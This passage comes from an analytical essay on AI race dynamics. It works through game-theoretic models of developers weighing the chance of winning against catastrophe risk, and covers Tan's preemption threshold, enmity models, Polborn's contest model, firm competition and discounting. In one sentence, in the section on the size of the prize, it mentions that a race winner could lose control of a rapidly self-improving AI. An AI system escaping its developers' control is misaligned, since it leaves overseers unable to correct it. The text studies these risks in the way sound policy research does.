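Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did, apart from the exception for reckless rivals. Anthropic has since changed that policy, and now argues that holding back alone could do harm. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful developers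 would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

This argument may be right about a complete stop in a close race, but it is weaker against a short delay by a lab with a long lead. Anthropic's change may also do harm by influencing rivals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says that honesty about such constraints is generally better than commitments a company won't keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

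### Why the size of the catastrophe drops out of Tan's model

Tan considers the extreme case of the increment argument, in which waiting would not lower the probability of catastrophe at all. He argues that the severity of the catastrophe would then make no difference to the race.

*D* is again what each of Tan's two rivals would lose in a catastrophe. Let *V* be what AGI is worth if it is safe, π the probability that it is safe, *I* the cost of deploying it, and *S* the share of its value that goes to the follower, the rival that comes second. The expected payoffs are:

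Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The leader pays the cost and gets the larger share of the value. The term (1 − π)*D* is the same for both, because an unsafe AGI kills the follower as surely as it kills the leader. A rival deciding whether to lead or follow subtracts one payoff from the other, and this term cancels out. Leading is better whenever *V* is above what Tan calls the preemption threshold:

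*V*ₚ = *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)π]

Tan compares this with a survival threshold, the break-even value for a leader that counts its own loss in full:

*V*ₛ = [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / [(1 − *S*)π]

Suppose deployment costs 1, the follower gets nothing, and AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe. The preemption threshold is 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, however large *D* is, but the survival threshold rises from 26.25 when *D* is 100 to 251.25 when *D* is 1,000. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region" because rivals deploy there even though they expect to lose by doing so.

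For example, if AGI is worth 10 and *D* is 100, the leader's expected payoff is −13 and the follower's is −20. If *D* is 1,000, the payoffs are −193 and −200. Leading is better by 7 in both cases. Each rival would prefer that nobody deployed, which would be worth zero, but in the model neither can prevent deployment by waiting. Deploying is therefore rational here, since it is the better of two terrible options.

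The probability of catastrophe still matters a little, because a leader can't benefit from an unsafe AGI. If AGI were only 10 percent likely to be safe, the preemption threshold would rise from 1.25 to 10. But it would rise only because the leader had a smaller chance of a prize, and the prospect of its own death would still not affect its choice.

Tan's published algebra has two slips, neither of which affects the cancellation. The suicide region exists when the preemption threshold is below the survival threshold. For *S* below one half, that simplifies to:

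*D* > *I* × *S* / [(1 − 2*S*)(1 − π)]

Tan instead prints *D* > [π*V*(1 − 2*S*) − *I*] / (1 − π). This can't be the condition for the region to exist, because it depends on what AGI is worth, while the two thresholds don't. When the follower gets nothing, the correct condition is *D* > 0. If AGI is worth 10, the printed condition requires *D* > 35, which is the value of *D* at which a prize of 10 falls inside the region.

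Tan also writes the width of the region as *V*ₚ − *V*ₛ, which is negative and falls as *D* rises, but the width is *V*ₛ − *V*ₚ. In the example, it is 25 when *D* is 100 and 250 when *D* is 1,000, so Tan is right that the region grows with the size of the catastrophe. As it grows, more of the deployments that would have happened anyway are expected to do more harm than good. A worse catastrophe doesn't cause more deployments, because the preemption threshold stays the same.

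Tan acknowledges that the model has only two rivals, who are equally good at safety and would lose equally in a catastrophe. But *D* cancels even if the losses are unequal. If one rival valued its own survival ten times as much, the larger *D* would appear in both of its possible payoffs and still cancel. Tan also points out that adding more rivals doesn't restore the deterrent, as long as each still expects the same danger whether it leads or follows.

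### What changes when waiting lowers the risk

Tan explicitly makes the crucial assumption that a player's choice to wait has no impact on the likelihood of global catastrophe. But in another of Tan's equations, AGI becomes safer the longer safety research continues before deployment. Both can be true only if, whenever a developer waits, a rival is certain to deploy when that developer would have, with the same precautions.

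If waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe by *c*, the follower's expected loss falls by *c* × *D*, and this part no longer cancels. When the follower gets no share of the value, a developer should deploy first only if π*V* − *I* > *c* × *D*. This is the earlier test, *G* > *c* × *L*, with π*V* − *I* as the gain and *D* as the private loss. The table shows how much AGI must be worth to justify deployment, with the same cost and safety as before.

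| Own contribution | Threshold if *D* = 100 | Threshold if *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| 2 percentage points | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| 20 percentage points | 26.25 | 251.25 |

The top row is Tan's preemption threshold. The bottom row is the survival threshold, which applies if waiting would remove the entire 20 percent risk. Most real decisions probably lie between them, where a larger catastrophe deters deployment, but less than it would if the developer were acting alone.

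Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which a larger *D* makes a first strike less attractive. The two cases differ in how much an actor's own choice adds to the risk. A state that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so almost all the danger in a first strike comes from its own decision.

It doesn't take much to reach a contribution of 2 percentage points. A 10 percent chance that the rival won't deploy would be enough, since one-tenth of a 20 percent risk is 2 points. A short delay would also be enough. If four years of safety research make AGI 80 percent likely to be safe, Tan's formula implies that three more months would make it about 82 percent likely. So a developer whose waiting delayed its rival by three months would have a contribution of nearly 2 points, provided the rival used those months for safety research.

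People disagree about whether real rivals would slow down. In the thread under Sharpe's essay, the commenter Larks described three ways a pause by one country might not raise the danger. The other country might gain such a long lead that it could be careful. It might feel less need to hurry and pause too. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling in the chips the leader used. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, made a point similar to the last one when discussing the essay. She argued that if the United States paused, its competitors would have no American frontier research to imitate and would take longer to reach the same insights themselves.

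Shulman replied to Larks that all three were possible, but he thought the first two less likely and expected the gap between the countries to close on balance. He worries that an early American pause would raise the probability of catastrophe, because a close race at the end would leave neither side time to make its systems safe. A leader that is a year ahead could use the year for testing just before deploying a very dangerous system. If it gave up the year earlier, while the systems were still fairly harmless, it would have no time left for that testing.

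Restraint can raise or lower the risk depending on when it happens, so "slowing down" is too vague to use in estimating one developer's effect. That effect also depends on whether the developer would delay research or only deployment, how long its lead is, and how much rivals depend on its work. Shulman and Elmore both describe plausible mechanisms, but neither gives figures that would show which effect is larger.

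*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes the benefits of waiting in a model of two states trying to develop superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost all economically useful work. A state can race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause to make its system as safe as possible, which slows its progress. A state with a long lead can pause and still have a good chance of winning, so its pause makes a safe outcome more likely. In the model, each state should therefore pause, even if the other races, if catastrophe would be bad enough for it.

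In some versions of the model, only the leading state should pause, while the one behind still races to catch up. Racing is hardest to avoid when the two are level. Roussel and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning as Tan, but reach the opposite conclusion about the size of the catastrophe because their model lets a pause reduce the risk. Their "pause" has to mean slower and safer progress, because a state that stopped for good could not still win. The model therefore supports a long period of testing more than a permanent ban by one country.

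Tan accepts that the danger can deter a developer when its rival isn't ready. If monitoring showed that the rival couldn't deploy for a long time, the leader could ignore the preemption threshold and wait until deployment was worth the risk. But if monitoring showed that a rival was about to succeed, the developer that was behind might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the gains.

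Tan is more doubtful that a limited AI disaster would slow the race, because it would raise both rivals' estimates of *D* equally. This conclusion holds only if a developer's own contribution to the risk is zero. With a contribution of 2 percentage points, a disaster that raised a developer's estimate of *D* from 100 to 1,000 would raise its threshold for deploying from 3.75 to 26.25, so the developer would wait for a much more valuable AGI. A disaster could also persuade a developer that its rival had become more cautious, which would make waiting even safer.

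### Developers who think they are safer than their rivals

The estimate also changes when a developer believes its own AGI would be safer than a rival's. Suppose it thinks its system has a 15 percent chance of causing catastrophe and the rival's has a 20 percent chance. If the rival is certain to deploy unless the developer goes first, going first lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, so the developer's contribution to the risk is negative.

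Tan calls the value of this reduction the "saviour premium" and defines it as *D*(π_self − π_rival), where π_self and π_rival are the probabilities that each system is safe. The premium is 5 when *D* is 100 and 50 when *D* is 1,000. A developer with these beliefs should accept a deployment cost of 1 even if the AGI had no other value. The worse it expects a catastrophe to be, the more reason it has to race.

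Tan's formula assumes that the rival will certainly deploy. If the rival might not, the developer has to compare its own 15 percent risk with 20 percent times the chance that the rival deploys. If that chance is 75 percent, the two are equal, and the developer's deployment doesn't change the risk. If it is 50 percent, the developer's deployment adds 5 percentage points to the risk, even though its system is safer. Deploying reduces the risk only if the chance that the rival deploys is greater than the developer's own risk divided by the rival's.

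The comparison also has to use the system the developer would deploy in a race. A lab might be able to build an AGI that was 90 percent likely to be safe if the lab took its time, but only 78 percent likely if it hurried. If a rival's AGI was 80 percent likely to be safe, the lab would be the safer developer only if it didn't hurry. If its hurrying also led the rival to take less care, the lab would have to count that extra danger as part of its own contribution to the risk.

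Such beliefs are easy to hold for the wrong reasons, and if the heads of two labs each think their own lab is the safer one, at least one of them is wrong. Shulman mentions self-serving bias as part of the motive for taking extra risk, and Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safety measures and underrate their competitors'. Tan finds the saviour's reasoning in public statements by several AI leaders. Musk presented xAI as a correction to competitors such as OpenAI and Google, while Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards.

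Honest mistakes can have a similar effect. Suppose ten developers each estimate how much safer their own racing would make the world, and their errors are random. The one that overestimates the most will be the first to race, even if the average estimate is accurate. Tan connects this with the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for the most optimistic member of a group to act when any member can act alone.

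High stakes make small errors more important. When *D* is 1,000, a belief that one's own system is a tenth of a percentage point safer is worth 1, enough to offset the whole deployment cost in Tan's example. No developer can measure the probability of catastrophe that precisely. Anthropic, for instance, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while still unsure whether the model had crossed the danger threshold that required them. It knows far less about a rival's unreleased system, because companies keep some safeguards secret and outsiders can't always detect a safeguard from a finished model's behavior.

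A developer could ask people who don't benefit from the answer to check its belief. Anthropic's policy provides for outside experts to review its reports on the risks from its models, although GovAI notes that the reports rely largely on what the company says about itself. To establish that one company is safer than another, the same reviewers would need similar access to both and would need to judge how each behaves under pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic have already worked together on evaluating models, so some comparison between rivals is possible.

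The developer's own conduct is also evidence of why it races. If it races because it fears a rival's poor safety, it should be eager to give that rival its best safety methods. In the example, raising the rival's chance of building a safe AGI from 80 to 85 percent would remove the whole saviour premium without anyone having to race. A developer that kept those methods secret, or kept racing after the rival had adopted them, would probably be racing for the prize.

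## Valuing a win against survival

The prize is what a developer would gain by winning, compared with a rival winning safely. It may include profit and staying in business for the company, and fame and power for the people who run it. Some of them also want to keep a particular rival from getting that power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI companies, recommends treating the leading developers as basically rational actors who think winning means "deciding the fate of humanity".

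Advanced AI may also bring gains that don't depend on who builds it. If a rival's AI discovers a cancer drug, the drug will work just as well for the founder who lost the race.

| Possible gain | If the developer wins | If a rival wins safely |
|---|---|---|
| New medicines, cheaper goods | Yes | Yes |
| Profit | Most of it | Little, or a runner-up's share |
| Survival of the company | Yes | Doubtful |
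| Fame for building AGI | Yes | No |
| Power over others | Yes | No |
| Keeping a feared rival from power | Yes | Only if a different rival won |

A developer has reason to race only for gains it would miss if a rival won. Suppose a founder values staying alive at 100, the benefits AGI would bring to everyone at 50, and being the winner at 10. If racing raises the founder's chance of winning from 30 to 50 percent, the expected gain from racing is 20 percent of 10, or 2. The shared benefits add nothing to this gain because the founder can expect them from a rival's AGI too.

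The shared benefits add to the loss, since a catastrophe would take them away along with the founder's life. With them, the founder should race only if doing so adds less than about 1.3 percentage points to the risk, compared with about 1.9 points without them. So if somebody else is going to build AGI anyway, the more good it would do for everyone, the weaker the founder's reason to race. If nobody else would build it, holding back would mean giving up the shared benefits, but the founder would also have no rival to race.

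The last row of the table is a special case. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies such as the United States getting AGI before authoritarian states such as China. A win by either company would achieve that, so taken alone, this concern gives OpenAI no reason to beat Anthropic. It might even be a reason to help whichever American lab is most likely to succeed safely. It becomes a reason to race only for a developer that trusts nobody else to win, or that thinks its own entry makes the feared rival less likely to win.

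### How much risk a win is worth

We can compare the value of winning with the value of survival by asking what the highest chance of catastrophe is that a developer would accept to turn a certain but safe defeat into a certain win. A developer who would accept at most 1 percent values the prize at about a hundredth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, while one who would accept up to 50 percent values the two equally.

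Money is a poor measure of how much a developer values winning against surviving. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, a founder with $10 billion at stake would seem to value winning at a thousand times their own life, and to be willing to take a 99.9 percent chance of dying for it. But Polborn (2025) points out in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that a $10 million value of life means that people will accept a slightly higher risk of death for somewhat higher pay, not that many would accept certain death for $10 million.

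Polborn's historical example is Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer told Compton that the heat of an atomic explosion might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans. Compton recalled thinking that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take any chance of ending humanity. Read literally, his statement means that no prize would justify any risk of human extinction.

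According to Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, which Polborn quotes, Compton later set a limit instead, saying he would not go ahead if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly lower, and the project continued.

If Compton thought the bomb would raise the chance of winning the war by 10 percentage points, his limit of three in a million implies that he valued victory over the Nazis at roughly 1/33,000 of the loss from extinction. He was counting everyone's death, and someone who counted only their own would have had much less to weigh against victory.

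Polborn calls the precision of Compton's figure "pure fantasy". In any one physical model of the explosion, the atmosphere either ignites or it doesn't, so the uncertainty was about whether the physicists had the right model. They sometimes didn't, as when a later hydrogen bomb test released two and a half times the predicted energy because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would stay nearly inert. If a more realistic estimate of the risk was 1 percent, going ahead for the same 10-point improvement in the chance of victory made sense only if victory was worth at least a tenth of the loss from extinction.

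*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that government officials in a future race could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. An official who accepted 10 percentage points of extra risk to raise the chance of winning by 50 points would be valuing the prize at a fifth of the loss or more, which is over 6,000 times Compton's figure.

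### Enmity between rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later models of AI races refer back to. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a randomly set level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

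A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team builds a safe AI, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team builds a safe AI. When *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, so a team would prefer a 99 percent risk of killing everyone to certain defeat.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. If the teams don't know how capable anyone is, themselves included, the equilibrium risk is

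1 − μ / (*e* × *n*)

or zero if that is negative. Here *n* is the number of teams, and μ is larger when skill matters more to the result and cutting corners matters less. If μ is 1, two teams at full enmity run a 50 percent risk of disaster. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk. Five teams run an 80 percent risk at full enmity and 60 percent at half. Knowing more makes things worse for the two teams at full enmity: if each learns its own capability, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak takes more chances.

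Enmity, *e*, combines greed and fear, because a team's choices depend only on the gap between how much it values its own success and how much it values its rival's. A company that badly wants the profits and a state that dreads conquest could therefore have the same *e*.

Limiting enmity to between 0 and 1 rules out some real possibilities. With enmity above 1, a team would rather everyone died than see its rival succeed, so even its own death in a catastrophe wouldn't deter it. The paper mentions this case but sets it aside. With enmity below 0, a team would prefer its rival to win, perhaps because it thinks the rival would use AI better. The model also has no outcome in which nobody builds AI, so it can show how much risk teams will take to beat each other, but not whether they would all have been better off without the race.

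### How a small prize can produce a large risk

An enmity of one half means that a team values winning over safe defeat as much as it values safe defeat over extinction. Polborn thinks almost everybody would refuse a gamble on those terms, and asks what happens when winning is worth much less.

In this model, each of *N* players chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any player crosses a danger threshold, whose position nobody knows, everybody gets −1. The risk therefore depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. If no one crosses the threshold, the players compete for a prize. The winner gets *v* and the others get 0, so *v* is the value of the prize as a fraction of the loss from catastrophe.

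The parameter α sets how decisive an advantage in strength is. Each player's chance of winning is its own strength raised to the power α, divided by the sum of everyone's strengths raised to that power. If α is 0, everyone has the same chance. With two players, the one that is 10 percent stronger has a 52 percent chance of winning if α is 1, 57 percent if it is 3, and 95 percent if it is 30. A low α could describe a market where customers readily use the second-best model, and a high α one where nearly everyone buys the best.

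If the risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are, Polborn's formula for the risk in the safest equilibrium is

Risk = 1 / [1 + *N*²(1 + *v*/*N*) / ((*N* − 1)α*v*)]

With two players, a prize worth a tenth of the loss, and α at 3, the fraction inside the brackets is 4 × 1.05 / 0.3, or 14, so the risk is 1/15, or 6.7 percent. If α is 30, the fraction is 1.4 and the risk is about 42 percent. The table gives the two-player results for other prizes.

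| Prize compared with loss | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 0.7% | 6.9% |
| One tenth | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| Equal | 33.3% | 83.3% |

If the prize is ten times smaller but the contest is ten times more decisive, the risk is almost unchanged. So a developer that cares far more about surviving than about winning can't conclude from that preference alone that it has little reason to race. Its reason to race also depends on how much a small advantage would improve its chance of winning.

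A player who values the prize at a tenth of the loss would accept at most a 9 percent risk for a guaranteed win. Yet in the more decisive contest, two such players end up facing a 42 percent risk for an even chance of winning. They get there by small steps. When the risk is 5 percent, loosening the restrictions by one-hundredth adds only 0.05 percentage points to it but raises the chance of winning by about 7.5 points, so the expected gain is more than ten times the expected loss. The other player then catches up, which cancels the advantage but leaves the added risk. Each further step brings a slightly smaller net gain, until at 42 percent there is none.

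The formula gives the best outcome the players can sustain, but maximal recklessness is always an equilibrium too, however small the prize. If everyone else has dropped all restrictions, a player who kept some would have a smaller chance of winning and would be no safer. Polborn suggests that players would naturally settle on the safest equilibrium, and notes that they would reach it if they moved in turn and could see each other's choices.

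The player who values winning most sets the risk for everyone. Suppose one founder values winning a tenth as much as survival, and another values the two equally. With α at 3, the risk is 33 percent, the same as if both founders valued winning as much as survival. The cautious founder matches the eager one because doing so improves the chance of winning without adding any danger. An observer therefore couldn't tell which founder cared more about survival from the looseness of the two labs' restrictions alone.

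That result assumes that all the danger comes from the most reckless player. If each lab's system could independently cause a catastrophe, the cautious founder would add to the risk by copying the eager one, and might do better to stay behind.

### Why two rivals can be worse than five

In Polborn's model, adding players makes the safest equilibrium safer. With a prize of a tenth and α at 3, the formula gives a risk of 6.7 percent for two players and 4.5 percent for five. This differs from most problems of shared harm, where more participants make things worse because each bears a smaller part of the damage.

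Part of the reason, in Polborn's words, is that "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". A player who sets off a catastrophe suffers the most important loss, their own life, whether one other person dies or 8 billion do.

The gain from taking more risk shrinks as the number of players grows. When two players are level, loosening the restrictions by one-hundredth raises a player's chance of winning by 0.75 percentage points. With five, the increase is only 0.48 points, because a small advantage is less likely to beat all the others. Each player is also less likely to win the prize, and so has less to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages recklessness. But when the prize is worth no more than the loss, this effect is too weak to outweigh the smaller gain from risk.

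The formula needs a correction for more than two players, because it only tests whether a player gains from a small change. With five players at a 4.5 percent risk, none would benefit from loosening its restrictions slightly, but one that loosened them by 35 percent would raise its chance of winning from 20 to 38 percent and be better off overall. The lowest risk at which no player would gain from either a small or a large change is about 4.7 percent. With α at 30, the correction is larger, from 32 percent to about 38. The figures for two players don't change, and the risk is still higher with two players than with five in both cases.

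In other models, by contrast, adding competitors gives each developer less reason to be careful. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where no team knows anyone's capability, a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins. Cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but with five teams, each has only a one-in-five chance of being the one whose carelessness matters. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe similarly rises from 53 percent with two racing labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Each lab in that model adds its own part of the danger, and a new lab reduces each existing lab's share and gives it one more competitor to take the prize from.

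These models differ in how much of the danger a developer controls. If the most reckless lab alone creates the danger, a lab that takes more risk than the rest causes all the extra danger, and the prospect of its own death deters it. If each lab is a separate source of danger, that deterrent weakens as labs are added.

Gan also compares how much of the racing comes from the prize and how much from ignoring harm to rivals. Removing the prize for speed cuts the three labs' risk from 75 percent to 12 percent. If each lab still competed for the prize but counted the full danger its research created for all three, the risk would fall only to 33 percent. Either change alone greatly reduces the risk because the two problems multiply each other. In the milder scenario, the prize accounts for less than half of the gap between racing and a common rule, on average.

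As in Polborn's model, it matters how strongly a lead affects who wins. Gan assumes that a lab one year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning, which puts the risk at 75 percent. The risk would be 49 percent if a lead counted half as much, and 81 percent if it counted twice as much. These figures are illustrations and not estimates, but they suggest that policies making second place more rewarding, or a lead easier to close, could reduce racing without changing anyone's view of the danger.

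### Racing for something that is not worth having

A developer can also compare winning and losing with a world in which nobody builds AGI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that, compared with a world without AGI, a firm expects to benefit from reaching AGI if the market is below a critical size, but that in larger markets firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them.

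A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose a firm values reaching AGI safely at 10, a rival's safe AGI at 0, and catastrophe at −100. With few firms, each spends heavily on safety and the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent. Reaching AGI first is then worth 95 percent of 10 minus 5 percent of 100, or 4.5. If more firms enter and all of them move resources from safety to speed, the risk rises to 15 percent and reaching AGI first is worth −6.5. But if a rival gets there first with the same risk, the firm expects −15, so it still does better by winning.

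Wioletta Dziuda, who co-wrote the paper, told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Tan describes the same cancellation, which is weaker if the firm's own withdrawal would lower the risk.

In the NBER paper, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety reverses at the critical size. When there are few firms, giving each more to spend can make AGI safer, because the firms put some of the extra money into safety, but in a crowded market it makes AGI more dangerous. It is therefore hard to say whether limits on computing power would help without knowing whether the industry is above or below the critical size.

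The firms also have a selfish reason to want rules. If one firm could convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them could end up better off. Bueno de Mesquita says that AI companies that call for regulation need not be acting out of public spirit. A founder who races hard while asking the government to stop everyone from racing may simply prefer that no one race.

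Companies may sometimes slow down without such rules. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. Each earns money throughout the race, more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely the further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research.

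If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. In between, the firms may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. The firms in this model can lose only future income, but that can be enough to restrain them because the runner-up stays in business and each firm can see and respond to what the other does. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, since a firm that breaks the pause can build a larger lead before the other reacts.

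A founder who wants to know how much the prize is distorting the company's judgment could start by estimating what the company would be worth if it lost the race, because the distortion depends heavily on whether the runner-up stays in business.

### Is the prize as large as developers think?

The case for national racing usually depends on AGI giving its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological superiority to dominate the world. *Against racing to AGI* argues that this advantage is far from certain, even for the country that builds AGI first.

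A small lead in AI may not give a country a decisive military advantage. If AI improves gradually, the country with the most advanced system might easily defeat one that was far behind but not one that was a few months behind. Staying far ahead may also be difficult, because improving the best systems can take more and more computing power and data, while followers can learn from the leader, including by training their models on the leader's outputs. Military power also depends on large numbers of weapons, which take time to manufacture even if an AI has designed them.

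Rivals can also act to close the gap. According to the paper, AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the highest level is enough to keep out a determined, well-funded government. A country falling behind could steal the leading model. If it thought its rival was about to gain permanent control, it might sabotage or bomb the data centers where the rival trains its AI.

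The main objection is that AI might start to improve itself so quickly that a small lead becomes enormous before anyone can respond. Dung and his co-author reply that such rapid progress would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI. A country that lost control would not dominate anyone. The prize would still have some value, because the winner might keep control, but the scenario with the largest prize would also be one of those with the highest risk.

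The paper then expresses these doubts as changes to a payoff table. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone racer gets 4 and the side it beats gets 0. Both sides get 3 if neither races and 2 if both race. The paper lowers the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because racing is dangerous, and the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 because the prize may be overrated. As before, A's payoff comes first.

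| After both changes | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but its payoffs don't yet give A a reason to restrain. If B restrains, A does equally well either way, and if B races, A does better by racing. So if A even slightly doubts that B will restrain, A should race. The authors ask readers to consider only the order of the payoffs, not their exact size, but the tie at 3 is part of that order. A would prefer restraint when B restrains only if the lone racer's payoff were below 3.

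Doubts about the prize would be more persuasive if they applied to the fear of losing as well as the hope of winning. If winning does not allow complete domination, losing can't be as bad as being completely dominated, so the loser's payoff should also rise from 0. If it rose to 2, A would do better by restraining when B races, since it would get 2 instead of 1. When B restrains, A would do equally well by restraining or racing.

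How bad it is to lose also depends on who wins. In a discussion under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, one reader argued that a victorious rival would probably not destroy the losers, and that a rival with similar values would shape the future much as the losers wanted. By that reasoning, winning should matter less in a race between two American companies than in one between the United States and China. The reader also argued that winning could be extremely valuable, because the winner might be able to use the resources of the whole reachable universe for whatever it cared about. To a strict utilitarian, or anyone who cared as much about those resources, the gain from winning could exceed the loss from extinction. The reader acknowledged that few politicians think this way, though an individual might want to win in order to live much longer.

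The commercial prize is also open to doubt. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, described a potential market of $28.5 trillion in an investor filing, with about 80 percent of it in business applications. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* points out that the world market for software and information technology is only $5 trillion to $6 trillion, so most of the rest would have to come from money now spent on office workers' wages. The essay argues that the windfall many investors expect the first lab to capture doesn't exist.

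Even if the market becomes that large, the prize for winning depends on how much of the gain the winner can keep. If several labs sell similar systems, competition will push prices down, and much of the gain will go to customers, including the losing labs' founders. The prize would be large only if the winner could keep others from offering something nearly as good for a long time.

A developer that races because it overvalues the prize is making a mistake, but not the mistake about danger that Barnett had in mind. It could estimate the risk of extinction perfectly and still race, so better evidence about that risk might not change its decision. Learning that the prize was small might not stop it either. In Polborn's more decisive contest, two players who valued winning only a hundredth as much as their own survival would still run a 7 percent risk of killing everyone.

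## Accounting for time, age and discounting

In the examples so far, all gains and losses arrive at the same time. In practice, a founder might get rich next year and die in a catastrophe ten years later, or risk dying next year in the hope of living for centuries.

A discount rate measures how much less a person cares about something because it is further away. At 3 percent a year, a year of life that begins ten years from now counts for about 74 percent as much as one that begins today, and a year that begins in 40 years counts for about 30 percent. If the rate is ρ, then *T* more years of life are worth

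[1 − exp(−ρ*T*)] / ρ

measured in years that begin today, or simply *T* if the rate is zero.

At an annual discount rate of 3 percent, 40 remaining years of life are worth 23.3 discounted years. A catastrophe today would destroy all of that value. A catastrophe in ten years would leave the first ten years, worth 8.6, and destroy the rest, worth 14.7, so the loss would be about 63 percent as large. At a 10 percent discount rate, it would be about 36 percent as large.

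Discounting favors racing when the profits come early and the catastrophe would come late. Suppose a catastrophe today would be a loss of 100, and racing adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in ten years. The expected loss, discounted to today, is 3.7 for a founder who discounts at 3 percent a year and 1.9 for one who discounts at 10 percent. If racing brings an immediate gain worth 2.5, the patient founder should hold back and the impatient one should race, even if they agree about the danger.

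Now reverse the order. Suppose launching an AI today has a probability *p* of killing this person at once, and otherwise adds 1,000 years to the 40 they have left. The highest risk worth taking makes the gamble exactly as good as the 40 years:

No discounting: (1 − *p*) × 1,040 = 40, so *p* is about 96 percent

3 percent: (1 − *p*) × 33.3 = 23.3, so *p* is about 30 percent

At 3 percent, even an endless life is worth only 33.3, and the person already has 70 percent of that without taking any risk.

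| Discount rate | Cost of catastrophe in ten years, compared with today | Highest risk worth taking today for 1,000 more years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 96% |
| 1% | 71% | 67% |
| 3% | 63% | 30% |
| 10% | 36% | 2% |

Impatience makes a developer more willing to race for quick profits but less willing to gamble on a very long life.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds the same pattern for a social planner who can choose fast growth under AI at some risk of extinction. With log utility and 30 percent growth, a planner who discounts at 1 percent would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 85 years away. At a discount rate of 5 percent, 30 years would be enough. If extinction would come either immediately or never, the planner would accept a risk of up to 69 percent when discounting at 1 percent, but only up to 34 percent when discounting at 5 percent.

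If extra consumption loses its value faster, both planners refuse almost any immediate risk, though the impatient one accepts slightly more (13 in a million, compared with 7 in a million for the patient one). Even without AI, slower growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling on wellbeing, so AI's main benefit is getting them there sooner. The impatient planner accepts more risk because this benefit comes early, whereas the loss from extinction extends over the whole future.

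A real developer's discount rate is hard to estimate. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments that put the average person's rate at about 33 percent a year, while economists' models of whole economies usually use about 5 percent. At 33 percent, a catastrophe in ten years would count for only 4 percent as much as one today. But the experimental estimates vary enormously with context, and a founder who spends ten years building a company before selling any shares can hardly be that impatient. Such choices are probably better evidence of a developer's discount rate than an average from experiments.

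Age is simpler than discounting because being old favors taking the risk whether the benefits or the catastrophe would come first. A catastrophe in ten years takes no years of life from someone who would have died by then. For the gamble on 1,000 extra years, at a 3 percent discount rate, the highest acceptable risk is 74 percent for a person with ten years left and 17 percent for a person with 60.

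### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the model of enmity between AI teams, makes the most detailed argument for accepting danger in return for longer lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to heart surgery that may kill a patient who will die of the disease without it, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

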